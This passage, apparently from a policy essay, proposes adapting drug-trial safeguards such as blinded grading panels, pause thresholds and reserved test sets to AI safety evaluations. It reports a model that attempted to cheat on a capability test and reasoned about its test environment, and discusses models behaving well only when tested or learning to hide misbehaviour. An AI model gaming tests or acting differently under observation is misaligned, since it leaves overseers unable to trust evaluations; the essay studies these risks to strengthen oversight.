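| Pause if the measured rate is at least 5% | 20 | Continue | Pause |
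| Pause only if the test establishes a rate above 5% | About 30 | Continue | Continue |

The disagreement between the staff and the panel matters only under the middle rule. A cautious enough threshold can therefore make up for lenient grading, but it can also trigger a pause for a model that rarely breaks the restriction. Under the first rule, a model that breaks it in only 2.5% of runs would still trigger a pause about 30% of the time.

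A company that applied the first rule to every test might never release anything. With the cheating attempts discarded, the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon reached 11,400 hours, so METR could rule out almost nothing from that test alone. It had to use other evidence to conclude that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The charter should therefore state what evidence would justify lifting a pause, as well as starting one.

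### Comparisons and rare events

Many AI tests have no control group, but a developer can often create one from an earlier model, the same model without its safeguards, or people working with only a search engine. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version. A test against a fixed threshold needs no control group, and graders can still be blind to which model they are judging. AI testing lacks a way to weigh harm against benefit within one experiment, as a DMC does when it compares deaths prevented with strokes caused. A panel reviewing hacking tests doesn't learn how much the model benefits its users, so it can advise on the danger but not on whether the benefits justify it.

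The scarcity of events is a more serious difficulty. In *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, the physician mxschons points out that drug trials test whether a product is safe for the people who take it, not whether someone could use it to harm others. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 well-funded groups could get dangerous help from a model, a developer would need about 3,000 attempts, all of them failures. At $1 million each, these would cost $3 billion, about 100 times mxschons's figure for a vaccine trial of similar size. Current tests typically use three to ten experts.

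Automated runs are far cheaper, but 3,000 runs of one model with similar instructions provide less independent evidence than 3,000 separate attackers would. Stopping boundaries and other methods that depend on counting events will therefore rarely transfer to misuse tests. Blinded grading still transfers, and it may matter more, because a single real success can show that the model has the capability. If a finding depends on one transcript, it is worth having it read by several people who don't know what result the company hopes for.

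### Speed, and the people who have to fix the model

A trial takes years, while OpenAI reached its August judgment on Astra in days. Blinded grading can be done that quickly if the graders are already under contract. If two people each spent an hour reading each of the 30 flagged runs, the grading would take 60 hours of work, which six graders could finish in two days. Very long transcripts would take more time, but a precautionary pause can begin before the grading does.

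Deeper reviews take longer. METR's study of Anthropic's research pace used data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report applied to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models but not to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. To address this, METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) proposed periodic assessments of each company as a whole instead of reviews of individual models. These assessments wouldn't go out of date with every release, but they would be less useful for deciding whether to release a particular model next week.

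Developers also have to read transcripts to fix their models. The analogy with a DMC is weakest here, because a drug stays the same throughout its trial, but an AI developer is supposed to change the model when a test goes badly. And if an agent is breaking into another company's computers, somebody has to stop it without waiting for a panel.

Keeping results from the developer for months would therefore be a mistake. The developer could use one set of tests for development, with transcripts open to everyone working on the model, and reserve another for release decisions. Engineers would receive the reserved transcripts after the panel had given its advice, and the next release decision would need new tests. Otherwise a model could pass because its training had covered the exact situations in the old tests.

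METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol gives a further reason for reserving tests. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that training had taught them to avoid detection. Once engineers have used a test to correct a model, better results on that test can't show whether the model behaves better or has learned to hide its misbehaviour.

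### When the blinding fails

Graders may recognise a model by its style, much as stomach complaints could reveal who was taking Contrave. An analyst can remove names and obvious phrases, then ask the graders to guess which model wrote each output. If they guess no better than chance, the blinding worked. If they often guess correctly, outside graders are still preferable to the developer's staff because they have less stake in the result. A refusal also reveals that a safeguard was on, and this is harder to hide when the test measures whether the safeguard works, so definitions in those tests should leave as little to judgment as possible.

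Blinding the graders can't prevent the model from recognising a test. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A model that recognises a test might behave well only during it, whereas a tumour's size doesn't depend on whether a radiologist is measuring it. A blinded panel would then grade the model's good behaviour accurately but reach the wrong conclusion about how it behaves elsewhere. Developers can reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by including transcripts from ordinary internal work, where there are fewer signs of a test.

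### Secrecy and enforcement

Transcripts from dangerous-capability tests may contain working attacks on real software, and companies want to protect their training methods. Gomez and colleagues suggest protecting this information during audits with tiers of access, time limits, caps on how much an auditor can retrieve, and "clean rooms", which are controlled environments for examining sensitive data. These measures suit a grading panel well because it needs to see particular outputs, not the code that trained the model.

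Letting the public check the panel is harder. McCandlish defended Anthropic's redactions to METR's November report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he conceded that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. The concern about helping rivals is reasonable, but a company could also use it to justify withholding the most alarming evidence.

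Reviewers can at least disclose how much the redactions matter. In its Frontier Risk Report, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text noted otherwise. In November, however, METR disclosed that the redactions included some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk, according to thezvi.

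Contracts can restrict reviewers even when companies behave well. METR understood that OpenAI would check its post on GPT-5.6 Sol only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions in response to that review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A grading panel's contract should give it the right to publish its counts, including how many runs it received and confirmed, since these reveal no exploits or training methods.

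The hardest objection to answer is that no regulator requires any of this before a release. A drug company pays for separate committees largely because the FDA might reject its results without them. An AI developer that disliked its panel's 6% figure could disband the panel and release the model based on its staff's 3.5%. Publishing the charter before testing would make this visible, and customers or investors might object. But if a competitor has just released a stronger model, the developer may decide to put up with the criticism.
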